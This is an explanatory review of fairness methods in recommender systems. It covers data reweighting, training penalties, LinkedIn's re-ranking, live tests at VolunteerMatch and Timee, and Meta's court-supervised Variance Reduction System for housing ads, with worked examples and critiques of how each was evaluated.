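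The critics are right that a fairness criterion can't be chosen mathematically, but there are reasons to prefer different criteria for different kinds of recommendations. For jobs and homes, equal access among eligible people is the most defensible criterion, because missing an option can affect someone's income for years and the law already forbids discrimination. For films and music, guaranteeing everyone a minimum quality of recommendations makes more sense than strict equality, because it is hard to see why a service should make one user's recommendations worse to match another's.

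## Which changes to the algorithm reduce unequal outcomes?

A platform that has chosen a fairness criterion can change the data its recommender learns from, the goal it trains toward, or the finished list of recommendations. Most of the evidence from live services concerns changes to how a site ranks items and how often it shows them. These changes can spread attention more evenly across items with little downside, but there is much less evidence that they help the users who get the worst recommendations.

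### Correcting the data

Inverse-propensity weighting corrects a log for the fact that people saw some items more than others. It gives each click more weight the less likely the person was to see the item:

*corrected clicks = the sum, over all clicks, of 1 ÷ chance that the person saw the item*

In the earlier example of a shop page with two slots, shoppers liked items A and B equally, but the log recorded 100 clicks on A and 50 on B. Every visitor saw A, so each click on A counts once. Only half saw B, so each click on B counts as 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, which brings B's total to 100 as well.

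The correction also stops the feedback loop. In the second round of that example, only a quarter of visitors saw B, so each of its 25 clicks counts four times and B's total is 100 again.

The log doesn't record who looked at which slot, so the shop has to estimate the chance of being seen. It can do this by swapping A and B at random for some visitors. If both items get half as many clicks in the second slot as in the first, about half the visitors must be looking at the second slot. A wrong estimate creates a new error. If the shop thought only a quarter of visitors looked there, it would credit B with 200 clicks and rank it above A.

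The method is least reliable for rarely seen items, which need the correction most. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 visitors see item C, and each has a 10% chance of clicking. One click would count 100 times and give the right total. But there is a 35% chance that nobody clicks, which makes C look worthless, and a 26% chance of two or more clicks, which makes C look at least twice as appealing as A. Capping the weights makes the totals steadier but brings back some of the bias. If nobody sees an item, there are no clicks to weight, and the platform can learn about it only by showing it.

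Weighting also can't correct the reasons people click. If employers ignore women's profiles out of prejudice, the corrected log will still contain that prejudice.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by collecting data in which the platform picked items at random for people to rate. In *Algorithmic bias in Recommender Systems*, Petrov (2026) compared methods on such data and found that using it helped some fairness methods but not all. The clearest result on a live service still comes from Zalando, where correcting for position modestly reduced popularity bias with no measurable drawback.

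### Penalizing unfairness during training

A model trains by adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its loss, a score for how wrong its predictions are. A fairness penalty adds the gap between two groups to that score:

*total loss = average error + λ × | error for group A − error for group B |*

The training software makes predictions for a batch of examples, works out the average error for each group, adds the penalty, and adjusts the model to reduce the total. It then repeats this with the next batch. The number λ sets how much accuracy the platform will give up to narrow the gap.

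Suppose a music service has 900 listeners under 40 and 100 older ones, and training could lead to any of three models:

| | Error, under 40 | Error, 40 and over | Average error | Total loss if λ = 0 | Total loss if λ = 0.1 | Total loss if λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.220 | **0.220** | 0.240 | 0.820 |
| Model 2 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.228 | 0.228 | **0.236** | 0.468 |
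| Model 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | **0.400** |

Without a penalty, training favors model 1, which makes poor recommendations for older listeners. With a small penalty, it favors model 2, which cuts older listeners' error by a quarter and raises younger listeners' error only slightly. With a large penalty, it favors model 3, which closes the gap only by making recommendations worse for younger listeners.

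Another approach is to try to remove information about a protected attribute, such as sex, from the numbers that represent each user in the model. Developers train a second network to predict the user's sex from those numbers, and train the recommender to make that prediction fail. This can also remove useful information about users' tastes, because tastes that differ between men and women help predict sex.

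*Aligning Performance with Contribution* (2026) compares recent methods, including one of this kind. In its test, each model ranks 100 items, one of which the user chose. A random order would put that item in the top ten 10% of the time, so the test is much easier than finding the item in a full catalog. Good results may not carry over to a real service.

### Re-ranking the finished list

*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) describes LinkedIn's method for re-ranking candidates in recruiters' searches. The method calculates the shares of women and men among everyone who matches the search, then keeps the list close to those shares from top to bottom.

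At each position, the algorithm multiplies each group's share by the position number. It rounds the result down to get the group's minimum and up to get its maximum. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the algorithm adds that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise, it adds the highest-scoring remaining candidate from the groups that haven't reached their maximum.

Suppose 60% of the matching candidates are men and 40% are women:

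| Position | By score alone | Minimum number of women so far | After re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, 0.95 | 0 | Man, 0.95 |
| 2 | Man, 0.94 | 0 | Man, 0.94 |
| 3 | Man, 0.93 | 1 | Woman, 0.91 |
| 4 | Man, 0.92 | 1 | Man, 0.93 |
| 5 | Woman, 0.91 | 2 | Woman, 0.90 |

The first woman moves from fifth place to third, and the second woman enters the top five. The man who scored 0.92 drops from fourth place to sixth.

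The rule always meets every group's minimum when there are up to three groups. With four or more, such as combinations of sex and age, it can miss some minimums, so the paper also proposes versions that plan further ahead.

LinkedIn chose re-ranking because it works with any model and engineers can add it as a separate component without rebuilding the rest of the system. It also runs after other rules that change the list, such as one that removes candidates who already work at the recruiter's company, so those rules can't undo its correction. But re-ranking can use only the candidates it receives. If women describe the same skills in words that the search doesn't match, they won't appear among the qualified candidates, and the minimum for women will be too low.

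### What happened on live services

LinkedIn's test had the strongest design. Over three weeks in 2018, a random half of its hundreds of thousands of recruiters saw re-ranked results and the rest saw the usual order. Re-ranking raised the share of searches with representative results from 33% to 95%. In a typical search, it raised the number of top 100 places going to the more underrepresented sex from about 77% to about 99% of that group's proportional share.

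The method apparently did not harm recruiters, the users in this case. Neither the number of messages they sent nor the number that candidates answered positively showed a statistically significant change. LinkedIn then applied the method to all recruiters worldwide.

It is less clear whether the candidates gained anything beyond a higher position. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020) points out that the LinkedIn study analyzed business metrics, not whether outcomes became more equal. For example, if recruiters sent 100 messages both before and after the change, the total would be the same whether the number sent to women rose from 35 to 45 or stayed at 35. A recruiter who prefers men can also skip the women, wherever they are ranked.

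VolunteerMatch is a US site that connects volunteers with charities. According to Stanford's *Researchers tap data science to aid volunteering nonprofits* (2026), the site listed opportunities by how near and how recent they were, so everyone in the same postal area saw the same ones first. Some charities got more volunteers than they could use while others got none.

The new ranking lowers an opportunity's score each time someone signs up. For example, if a park cleanup starts with 10 points and a food bank with 8, and each sign-up subtracts a point, the food bank moves into first place after three people sign up for the cleanup.

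The researchers tried this in Dallas–Fort Worth and Southern California and compared the change in each area with the change elsewhere over the same period. *Redesigning VolunteerMatch's Search Algorithm* reports that the weekly number of opportunities with at least one sign-up rose by about 8% in both experiments, with no significant fall in total sign-ups. It estimates that an extra 30,000 sign-ups a year nationwide would go to opportunities that would otherwise have had none. VolunteerMatch made the new ranking its default.

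This is direct evidence of a benefit to providers. Volunteers probably gained too, because when 50 people sign up for a job that needs one, 49 will be disappointed. But the main outcomes measured were sign-ups, not whether people ended up volunteering.

The most recent live test more directly concerns users' access to jobs. Timee is Japan's largest platform for one-off shifts, with more than 7 million registered workers in 2024. Workers mark jobs as favorites and get a notification when an employer posts a shift. According to *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026), a recommender that maximizes favorites sends too many people to popular jobs with few openings. Suppose 1,000 workers have marked a café that posts 5 shifts a month, and 50 have marked a warehouse that posts 40. Another worker who marks the café has very little chance of a shift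 there, but the new favorite still counts as a success for the recommender.

The new system limits how often it recommends each job, and adjusts the limits according to how many shifts the employer has recently posted and left unfilled. In a simulation based on Timee's data, the share of active job seekers who found work in each round rose from 57.6% to 70.0%.

In January and February 2026, Timee made this system the default in Aomori prefecture and kept the old one in nearby Iwate. Testing a whole region matters because a comparison of individual workers could show a benefit even if the system only moved shifts from one worker to another. Sekiya and colleagues found that the number of workers matched with shifts rose, and fewer jobs went almost unseen. Workers marked about as many favorites as before. The share of posted shifts that employers filled did not change detectably, which the researchers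 attribute to favorites building up slowly over more than a month.

Because each group had only one region, a local event such as a large employer's hiring drive could have caused part of the difference. The main results are also totals and averages, which don't show whether the gains went to workers who had previously struggled to find shifts.

Each recommendation also became more likely to lead to a favorite, apparently because the old system kept showing people the same jobs. In this rare case, spreading attention more evenly appears to have improved recommendations for users as well.

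### A field test of calibrated popularity

The methods at LinkedIn, VolunteerMatch and Timee start from the interests of the people or organizations that the site recommends. Calibrated popularity, which applies calibration to the popularity of items instead of their genre, starts from the user's taste:

*list score = (1 − λ) × relevance − λ × mismatch with the user's usual mix*

In *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation*, Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues (2023) tested this method on film recommendations at TV 2, a Norwegian broadcaster. They set λ to 0.9, a strong correction, and gave half the users the re-ranked lists.

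The standard settings barely changed what people saw. In a list of ten films, re-ranking mostly replaced those near the end, which many users never scrolled to, so the team re-ranked only the first five. The usual cutoff counted the top 20% of films as popular, which made almost every user look like a fan of popular films. Fewer than 30% of users received any change. The team therefore counted only the top 5% as popular, and later the top 2.5%. In a final phase, they chose the replacement films at random.

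| Version | Click rate without re-ranking | Click rate with re-ranking | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% count as popular | 24.87% | 25.18% | +1.25% |
| Top 2.5% count as popular | 18.91% | 18.12% | −4.18% |
| Replacements chosen at random | 22.59% | 23.10% | +2.25% |

Only the last change was clearly significant in the paper's tests (p = 0.02). The other two had p-values of 0.06 and 0.05. The tests were also one-sided, which makes a result look stronger than the usual two-sided test does.

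The first phase shows at most that mild re-ranking didn't reduce clicks. It doesn't show that matching people's tastes helped, because random replacements did at least as well. Klimashevskaia and colleagues suggest that people may simply have been curious about films they hadn't seen before. The results also combine fans of obscure films with everyone else, so we can't tell whether the people most disadvantaged by popularity bias got better lists.

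In the first phase, people in the re-ranked group watched 2,884 different films, compared with 2,545 in the other group. But the recommendations had shown them only 2,682 films, so they must have found some elsewhere.

Tests like this are rare. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes another, a two-week trial on an Austrian newspaper's website. The researchers concluded that recommending articles by content could reduce popularity bias for anonymous readers, but two major news events disrupted the trial.

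### What do users think of the fairer list?

User studies can measure things that click data can't, such as whether people feel that a list suits them. But most of the user studies of popularity bias covered in that survey had only a few dozen participants.

Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues (2024) found in *Putting Popularity Bias Mitigation to the Test* that less familiar songs gave listeners a sense of discovery, which can make them more satisfied. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach describe an online study in which 56 people generally noticed differences between algorithms in how well the popularity of the music matched their own tastes. An earlier study that asked about popularity in general had not found this.

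Users seem less willing to accept the removal of gender bias. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) cites recent user studies in which people often preferred gender-biased recommendations to debiased ones, even when they knew about the bias.

There are at least two possible explanations for why users disliked the debiased lists. Debiasing may have removed information about people's real tastes, which made the lists worse. Or users may have preferred the options they were used to seeing. A woman might choose a list of office jobs over one that includes engineering because few women she knows are engineers. Her preference matters, but it doesn't justify hiding engineering jobs from other women who would want them.

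A biased list of films does less harm, so users' preferences are a stronger reason to leave it alone. A platform could also let people choose how much variety they want, which would respect their preferences without assuming that every woman has the same ones.

### Who gains and loses in offline tests?

Offline tests are weaker evidence of benefit, but they can compare many methods and show results for each group of users. In *Exploring the Effect of Context-Awareness and Popularity Calibration on Popularity Bias*, Forster, Kopeinik and colleagues (2025) applied calibrated popularity to recommendations of places such as restaurants and shops. They sorted 1,500 users in each dataset by the popularity of the places each user visited. The bottom fifth were niche users and the top fifth were mainstream users.

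Full calibration, with λ set to 1, brought the popularity of the recommended places much closer to people's histories. These were the effects on accuracy, measured by NDCG:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foursquare, niche users | 0.040 | 0.031 | −21% (not significant) |
| Foursquare, users in between | 0.108 | 0.092 | −15% |
| Foursquare, mainstream users | 0.166 | 0.155 | −6% |
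| Yelp, niche users | 0.019 | 0.021 | +7% (not significant) |
| Yelp, users in between | 0.030 | 0.022 | −28% |
| Yelp, mainstream users | 0.065 | 0.054 | −18% |

On Yelp, the gap between mainstream and niche users shrank by 28%, but about nine-tenths of that change came from worse recommendations for mainstream users. If a company reported only the gap, this would look like a success. On Foursquare, there is no sign that niche users gained, and their loss could be due to chance because there were only 300 of them.

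A milder version, which balanced accuracy against calibration, caused no significant loss of accuracy in either dataset, but it also had much less effect. On Foursquare, it reduced the popularity lift by 0.5%, compared with 30% under full calibration.

On Yelp, changing the model helped niche users more than re-ranking did. A model that also considered where people had just been and how far they would have to travel scored 0.043 for niche users, more than twice the standard model's score. It did much worse than the standard model for mainstream users, so a platform would do best to use each model for the users it suits. But on Foursquare, the same model more than halved accuracy for niche users.

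Recommending less popular items to everyone can also make recommendations less suitable. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) tested this on four datasets. On three of them (two of films and one of beers), the recommender already suggested items that were mostly less popular than its users' tastes called for, and recommending even less popular items made the mismatch worse. A method that estimated the mismatch for each user and corrected it in either direction made recommendations fit users' tastes better, while leaving their overall popularity about the same.

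This seems to contradict the earlier studies that found popular films were recommended too often from the same kind of data, but those studies used different algorithms. A platform should therefore measure whether its system recommends popular items too often or too rarely before correcting it.

Offline results for providers are more encouraging, as in the restaurant simulation, where re-ranking left far fewer venues without visitors.

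### Do newcomers tire of unfamiliar items sooner?

Methods that promote less popular items make people look through more unfamiliar ones. Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) argue in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* that this benefits people only up to a point, which newcomers reach sooner.

The researchers used old logs of film ratings and music listening. For each user, they sorted recommendation lists from least to most varied and checked how often a list contained the item the person chose next. They defined a user's limit as the first step at which more variety brought no further gain. People with short histories mostly reached their limit at low levels of variety, while the limits of people with longer histories differed more from person to person.

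A fairness correction could plausibly hurt newcomers more. The system has little data on them, so an unfamiliar item is more likely to be a bad recommendation, and they have had fewer good recommendations to make them trust the system. But the study did not measure fatigue or apply a fairness correction. The differences in variety came from ordinary recommenders.

The definition alone may also produce the result. If none of a person's first few lists contains the item they chose next, their score stays at zero from one step to the next. Under the definition, this lack of gain means they have already reached the limit. This is more likely for someone with only a few lists to test. Greenwood and colleagues found no extra harm to newcomers on average in their arXiv test.

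It is sensible to apply a weaker correction to new users until there is better evidence. This would have little downside, because the system can recommend more unfamiliar items to them once it has enough data to predict what they like.

Yan and colleagues cite a warning that corrections can also expose creators to harassment by showing their work to people outside their preferred audience. For example, a lesbian comedian might not want a platform to spread her videos evenly among all its viewers.

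### Can a late correction undo an early advantage?

A correction may come too late if popular items have already gathered most of the clicks. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues, 2025) simulates a method for giving new creators a fair start on a social media site. The site shows each viewer two creators, one after the other. For every pair, half the viewers see one creator first and half see the other first, so the order favors neither. The site then returns to its usual recommendations.

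An outcome counted as fair to a creator if they ranked at least as high by followers as by quality. On a new site with 100 creators, each creator got a fair outcome in at least 80% of the simulations. When the site recommended creators in proportion to their followers from the start, the worst-off creator got a fair outcome in 57% of them. Viewers were just as satisfied either way.

The researchers then started the simulation with part of the real history of 100 film noirs. The method helped when the simulation began with less than 5% of that history. At 5.3%, the method did no better than recommending by popularity, and with much more data it did worse.

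However, the simulated viewers made the early advantage almost impossible to undo. They all agreed on which films were best and followed a new one only if it was better than everything they already followed. If everyone already followed the best and third-best films, nobody would follow the second-best, no matter how often the site recommended it. Real people often like a film without thinking it is the best they have seen.

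The effects of the late-night campaign on the short-video platform lasted for weeks after it ended, which suggests that established systems can change. Correcting a new service early is still better because there is less to undo, but the simulation is not a good reason to stop trying to correct old ones.

### Why companies rarely use these methods

Researchers have proposed far more methods than companies are known to have tried. Yan and colleagues interviewed 11 people who build recommenders at seven large technology companies, each of which served more than a billion customers a year.

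Teams building recommender systems first had trouble deciding what fairness meant for their product. Users and providers often want different things, and a definition that suits a shop may not suit a video site. A correction that works this month may also fail after the model retrains on people's responses to the corrected recommendations.

Other obstacles came from how the companies worked. Engineers struggled to find time to work on fairness, and they did not share a vocabulary with the lawyers, data specialists and fairness teams whose help they needed. For example, a lawyer may ask whether the system discriminates, while the engineer needs to know which gap to measure and how large a gap is acceptable. The interviews took place in 2022 and included only technical staff, so they may not reflect how companies work now or how managers see the problem.

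Yan and colleagues cite research showing that staff often have to link fairness to a business goal to get support for it, and that companies may avoid measuring unfairness because finding it could increase their legal liability. LinkedIn and VolunteerMatch had an easier decision because their tests found no significant loss in the totals they cared about. A method that helped badly served users but reduced clicks by 2% would be much harder to defend inside a company.

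Even when companies test a correction, they may not learn whether it was fair. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) reviewed studies of methods meant to reduce bias as systems retrain. Of these studies, 54% measured only performance, such as clicks or accuracy, 29% measured both performance and fairness, and 17% measured only fairness. Live tests and work by companies were the most likely to use performance measures.

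Legal pressure can give a company a reason to act even when fairness brings in no money, as it did with Meta's ad delivery in the United States.

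## Did Meta's correction of its ad delivery widen access to opportunities?

Meta's US housing ads are the best-documented case of a large live recommender operating under a court-supervised fairness rule. The correction made the audiences for these ads more balanced by race and, to a lesser extent, by sex. But in the first independent test, corrected ads reached about 10% fewer people for the same money. The researchers also found that both groups usually lost when one of the ads was corrected.

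### How the settlement came about

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) investigated Facebook's housing ads on its own initiative and charged the company with housing discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. Facebook chose to answer the charge in federal court, so HUD passed the case to the Justice Department. After years of negotiation, the Justice Department sued Meta and announced a settlement on the same day, June 21, 2022. The court approved the settlement six days later.

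According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, the suit alleged discrimination in how advertisers could choose their audiences, in a tool that found people similar to a group the advertiser had picked, and in ad delivery. It was the department's first case about algorithmic bias under the Act.

Meta admitted no wrongdoing, as the U.S. Department of Justice (2022) told the court. It paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act but trivial for a company of its size. The changes it agreed to make mattered more. Meta stopped offering the similarity tool for housing ads and built the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which narrows the demographic gap between the people eligible to see an ad and the people who see it. VRS started in January 2023, and Meta later chose to apply it to job and credit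 ads too.

### What the system measures

VRS compares two percentages for each group. The delivery share is the group's share of the ad's impressions. The eligible share is based on everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting, and is the group's share of all the ads those people saw on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The gap between the two is what Meta calls variance, which is not the same as variance in statistics:

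*variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of | eligible share − delivery share |*

Suppose the eligible audience is 50% men and 50% women, but 40% of the impressions go to men and 60% to women. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so moving 10% of all impressions from women to men would close the gap.

In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), Meta's engineers defend this baseline. They argue that Meta already restricts how advertisers can target these ads, and that the targeting still reflects whom the advertiser wants to reach, so the ads should stay reasonably relevant. A comparison with the eligible audience will also catch a skew that arises because other advertisers bid more for women, which a test with paired ads can miss.

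One drawback is that people who see more ads count for more. If equal numbers of men and women fit the targeting, but the women see two-thirds of all the ads, an audience that is two-thirds female has a variance of zero. This weighting is practical because Meta can show ads only to people who are using its apps, but it builds past delivery into the definition of fairness. Ebadolahi (2025) argues in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that the goal should not depend on earlier delivery.

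The measure can also hide the exclusion of a small group. If Black people make up 10% of the eligible audience and the ad reaches none of them, the variance is only 0.1, the same as for the 40/60 split.

Meta knows most users' sex from their profiles but has to estimate race from surnames and postal areas. It also adds random noise to the counts to protect users' privacy.

### How the system changes the auction

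VRS works by changing the ad's bid in the auction described earlier:

*total value = advertiser's bid × VRS multiplier × estimated action rate + ad quality score*

Each time a housing ad could be shown to a user, one model predicts whether showing it would improve the balance of the ad's impressions by sex, and another does the same for race. The models receive a summary of the user's behavior that leaves out sex and race, and a record of which groups have received too few impressions so far. They therefore have to learn which behaviors are associated with those groups.

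If both models indicate a higher bid, VRS raises it. Otherwise, one version that Meta tested left the bid unchanged and another lowered it. The second version therefore seems to lower the bid even when the models' results conflict, for example when showing the ad to a White woman would improve the balance by sex but worsen it by race.

The difference between raising and lowering bids matters a great deal. In the earlier example of a garage advertising for a mechanic, the ad won 80% of the auctions for men and 60% of those for women. With 1,000 auctions for each sex, VRS could close the gap in either of two ways:

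| | Impressions for men | Impressions for women | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 800 | 600 | 0.07 |
| Raise the bid for women by half | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| Lower the bid for men by a third | 600 | 600 | 0 |

Both corrections produce a perfect score, but only raising the bid gives women more impressions, 200 in this case. Lowering it is leveling down, because it takes 200 impressions from men without giving women any more.

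Raising the bid also costs the garage more, and its budget may not cover the increase. If the budget buys only 1,400 impressions at the old price, an equal split gives women and men 700 each. If the correction raises the average price by 17%, the budget buys only about 1,200, or 600 each. Women then get no more impressions than before, even though VRS raised the bid for them.

In a two-week randomized test, Timmaraju and colleagues counted the ads whose variance was above 10%. The version of Meta's correction that only raised bids reduced that number by 54% for sex and 30% for race. The version that also lowered bids reduced it by 76% for sex and 54% for race.

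Lowering bids was bound to score well on this measure because it does not count the impressions that people lose. The paper does not report how many people the ads reached or how much the ads cost.

### Did Meta meet its targets?

In January 2023, Meta and the government agreed on what share of housing ads had to stay within a variance of 10% and what share within 5%. These targets rose in stages during 2023. By the end of the year, 91.7% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions had to be within 10% for sex, and 81.0% for estimated race (U.S. Department of Justice, 2023).

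The consulting firm Guidehouse checked Meta's compliance. These are the results for ads with more than 1,000 impressions from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the first report, and Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the fifth:

| | First target | Result, January–April 2023 | Final target | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
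| Sex, within 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, within 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, within 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in both periods. In a July 2023 update to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), the company called the first report "another step to help advance fairness and equity in our ads system."

The reports are good evidence that Meta calculated its results correctly, but weaker evidence that the underlying data were right. Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, Guidehouse, with the government's consent. Guidehouse worked from Meta's totals for each ad, and its results matched Meta's exactly. It also tested parts of Meta's process on artificial data, but did not run its own ads or receive any cost information.

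The privacy noise probably did not make Meta's results look better overall. When Guidehouse ran artificial data through Meta's process, the noise cut the share of ads within 5% for race from 54% to 33%. But in its later report, Guidehouse warned that noise could make ads with few impressions look more balanced than they were.

### What happened when researchers bought the ads

In their 2025 evaluation, Imana and colleagues ran the same ads with and without VRS. Advertisers have to label housing ads, which turns VRS on, so the researchers could not run a real housing ad without it. Instead, they used ads for a hair product, golf, two colleges, insurance and financial services, and labeled one copy of each as housing.

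Each audience came from a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Each ad ran for one day on a $20 budget. The researchers repeated every test on three audiences and tested race and sex separately, which made 36 pairs of ads.

In all 18 tests, VRS reduced the variance by race from above 10% to below 10%, and in 15 of them to below 5%. The variance by sex needed much less correction, because 15 of the 18 ads were already within 5% without VRS. Many housing ads may likewise meet the targets for sex without VRS, so the share of ads that comply doesn't show how much VRS reduced the variance.

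The researchers couldn't see the eligible shares that Meta used, so they estimated them from the average audience of the VRS ads. This is somewhat circular, because ads tend to be close to their own average. But a separate check supports the estimate. The average VRS audience was 42% Black, and about 43% of the people on the lists whom Meta could match to accounts were Black.

Across all the pairs, ads with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. Suppose the garage's costs rose by that much and each of its impressions went to a different person. Its budget would then reach 625 men and 625 women instead of 800 men and 600 women, so 25 more women and 175 fewer men would have a chance to see the job.

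Imana and colleagues also broke down the results for the hair product, which the system showed mostly to Black users and women when VRS was off. In four of the six pairs, both compared groups saw the ad less when VRS was on. In another pair, far fewer people in one group saw the ad, without a matching gain in the other. Missing a hair ad does little harm, but the same pattern in housing ads would mean that the correction helped neither group find a home.

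These campaigns were small and short, and VRS took a few hours to have an effect, so the costs could differ for an ad that runs for months. The two copies of each ad went to different audiences to keep them from competing with each other, so one copy may have faced stronger competition from other advertisers. The housing label could also affect delivery in ways unrelated to VRS. The rise in cost is plausible and fairly consistent, but its exact size may not apply to real housing ads.

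### A weaker correction for jobs and credit

The voluntary extension to job and credit ads seems to have done much less. When Imana and colleagues labeled the hair ad as housing, 43% to 44% of its impressions went to Black users. When they labeled it as a job or credit ad, the figure was 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% without VRS. The variance stayed above 10%.

This comparison used only one ad on three audiences, but it is a reason not to assume the housing results apply to jobs. The settlement set no targets for job or credit ads, so Meta could apply a weaker correction to those ads without violating its terms.

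### What the terms allowed

Imana and colleagues argue that Meta could have met the settlement's targets without giving more people access to housing ads. Their first objection is that the targets are based on impressions instead of reach, the number of people who see an ad. If Meta shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women have equal shares of the impressions and the variance is zero for a balanced audience, even though 100 times as many men have seen the ad. Basing the targets on reach would fix this.

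The targets also allow leveling down, because they don't stop the total number of impressions from falling. The researchers suggest requiring VRS to deliver at least as many impressions as the ad would have had without it. In the garage example, this would rule out the correction that gives each sex 600 impressions. Because someone would have to pay for the extra impressions, they also suggest that Meta share the cost with advertisers.

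Finally, every ad above the minimum size counts equally toward the targets, so Meta could meet them by correcting mostly small ads. Suppose 81 ads have 1,000 impressions each and 19 have a million each. Correcting only the 81 small ads would meet the 81% target for race while covering 0.4% of the impressions.

To see how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues looked at about 33,000 political ads on Meta's platforms. Leaving out the largest 19% of ads would exempt 79% of the impressions, while leaving out 19% at random would exempt about 19%. They do not claim that Meta left out the largest ads. They recommend setting separate targets for small and large ads and having the reviewer check whether the ads that miss the limit are unusually large.

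In Guidehouse's fifth report, 85.5% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions were within 10% for race, compared with 83.8% when it included ads with as few as 300 impressions. This is slightly reassuring, because larger ads did a little better. But an ad with 2,000 impressions is still small, so these figures don't rule out worse results for the very largest campaigns.

In an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn that draws on the same evaluation, Ebadolahi adds that VRS corrects only for sex and race, although the government's lawsuit also covered religion, disability, family status and national origin. VRS also treats sex and race separately. Suppose an ad's eligible audience has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women, but the ad reaches only Black men and White women, in equal numbers. Half of the viewers are women and half are Black, so both variances are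 zero, although no Black woman has seen the ad.

### Would splitting the budget work better?

Imana and colleagues also tried a simple alternative, dividing the $20 equally among four campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. They compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign using VRS.

In most of the 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in the group studied, whether Black, White, male or female. They also cost less per person reached. This suggests that VRS reduced reach because of how Meta designed it, since an audience could be made more balanced without being made smaller.

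One possible explanation is that VRS raises bids by a fixed multiplier, which can win expensive auctions when cheaper ones would do. A campaign for a single group can be delivered to the people in that group who cost the least to reach. The experiment did not test this.

Equal budgets do not guarantee equal reach. If it costs $10 to reach 1,000 men and $20 to reach 1,000 women, spending $10 on each group reaches 1,000 men and 500 women. To reach equal numbers with the same $20, the advertiser would have to spend $6.67 on men and $13.33 on women, which would reach about 667 of each. A platform could adjust the split as the campaign runs, but it would have to decide whether reaching 167 more women is worth reaching 333 fewer men.

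Most advertisers couldn't split a housing budget this way themselves. They rarely know the race of the people they target, and the settlement barred Meta from offering housing advertisers targeting options that directly describe protected characteristics. Meta could do it for them, using the race estimates it already makes for VRS. Imana and colleagues present the method as a sign that better designs exist, not as a finished solution.

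### Is Meta still using the correction?

The settlement required Meta to run VRS only until June 27, 2026, unless the court or the parties extended its term. It is unclear whether they did, or whether Meta has kept the system running voluntarily since then.

Public reporting had declined well before that date. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case was last updated in January 2025 and lists no compliance report after the fifth, which Guidehouse revised in December 2024. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta's housing ads, regardless of what happened to the settlement.

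## What protects users from having their biases exploited?

Balancing the audience for a housing ad doesn't protect someone whose feed is shaped by their hasty clicks, or who buys something because of a false countdown timer. Platforms could protect these users by ranking posts differently, users could take more control of their feeds, and lawmakers could ban the worst practices. Experiments on new rankings and user control have found small benefits at best, and there is little evidence that the people who are easiest to exploit benefit the most.

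### Ranking by what people say they want

Clicks can be a poor guide to what people want, so the obvious alternative for a recommender is to ask them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tried this with 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

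Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies and viewing time. The tweets it chose expressed more anger than the most recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility between political sides (by 0.24). Overall, people wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the most recent ones, and they wanted its political tweets less, although Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

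The researchers then simulated a third feed. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. It contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the other side, and it showed readers fewer tweets from their opponents.

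Ranking by users' stated preferences therefore removed much of the content that upset them, but not the content that flattered their political loyalties. Agan and colleagues' Facebook audit had suggested that this kind of ranking would reduce favoritism by race and religion. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favor their own political side deliberately as well as automatically.

A small change to the rule avoided this problem. When someone wanted more tweets like 14 of the 20, only ten could fit, and the first version picked ten of those 14 at random. A second version picked the ten least hostile instead. It greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side, and it never replaced a tweet they wanted with one they didn't.

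However, nobody used either of these feeds. The same survey answers were used both to choose the tweets and to measure how readers felt about them. Someone angered by a tweet will probably say they don't want more like it, so a feed built from these answers was almost bound to make readers less angry. The choice was also limited to about 20 tweets, half of them selected for engagement.

On a real platform, few users answer surveys or press buttons such as "Do not recommend", so the system would also have to predict everyone else's answers from theirs. If people with more time answer more often, the system may predict their considered preferences more accurately than other people's.

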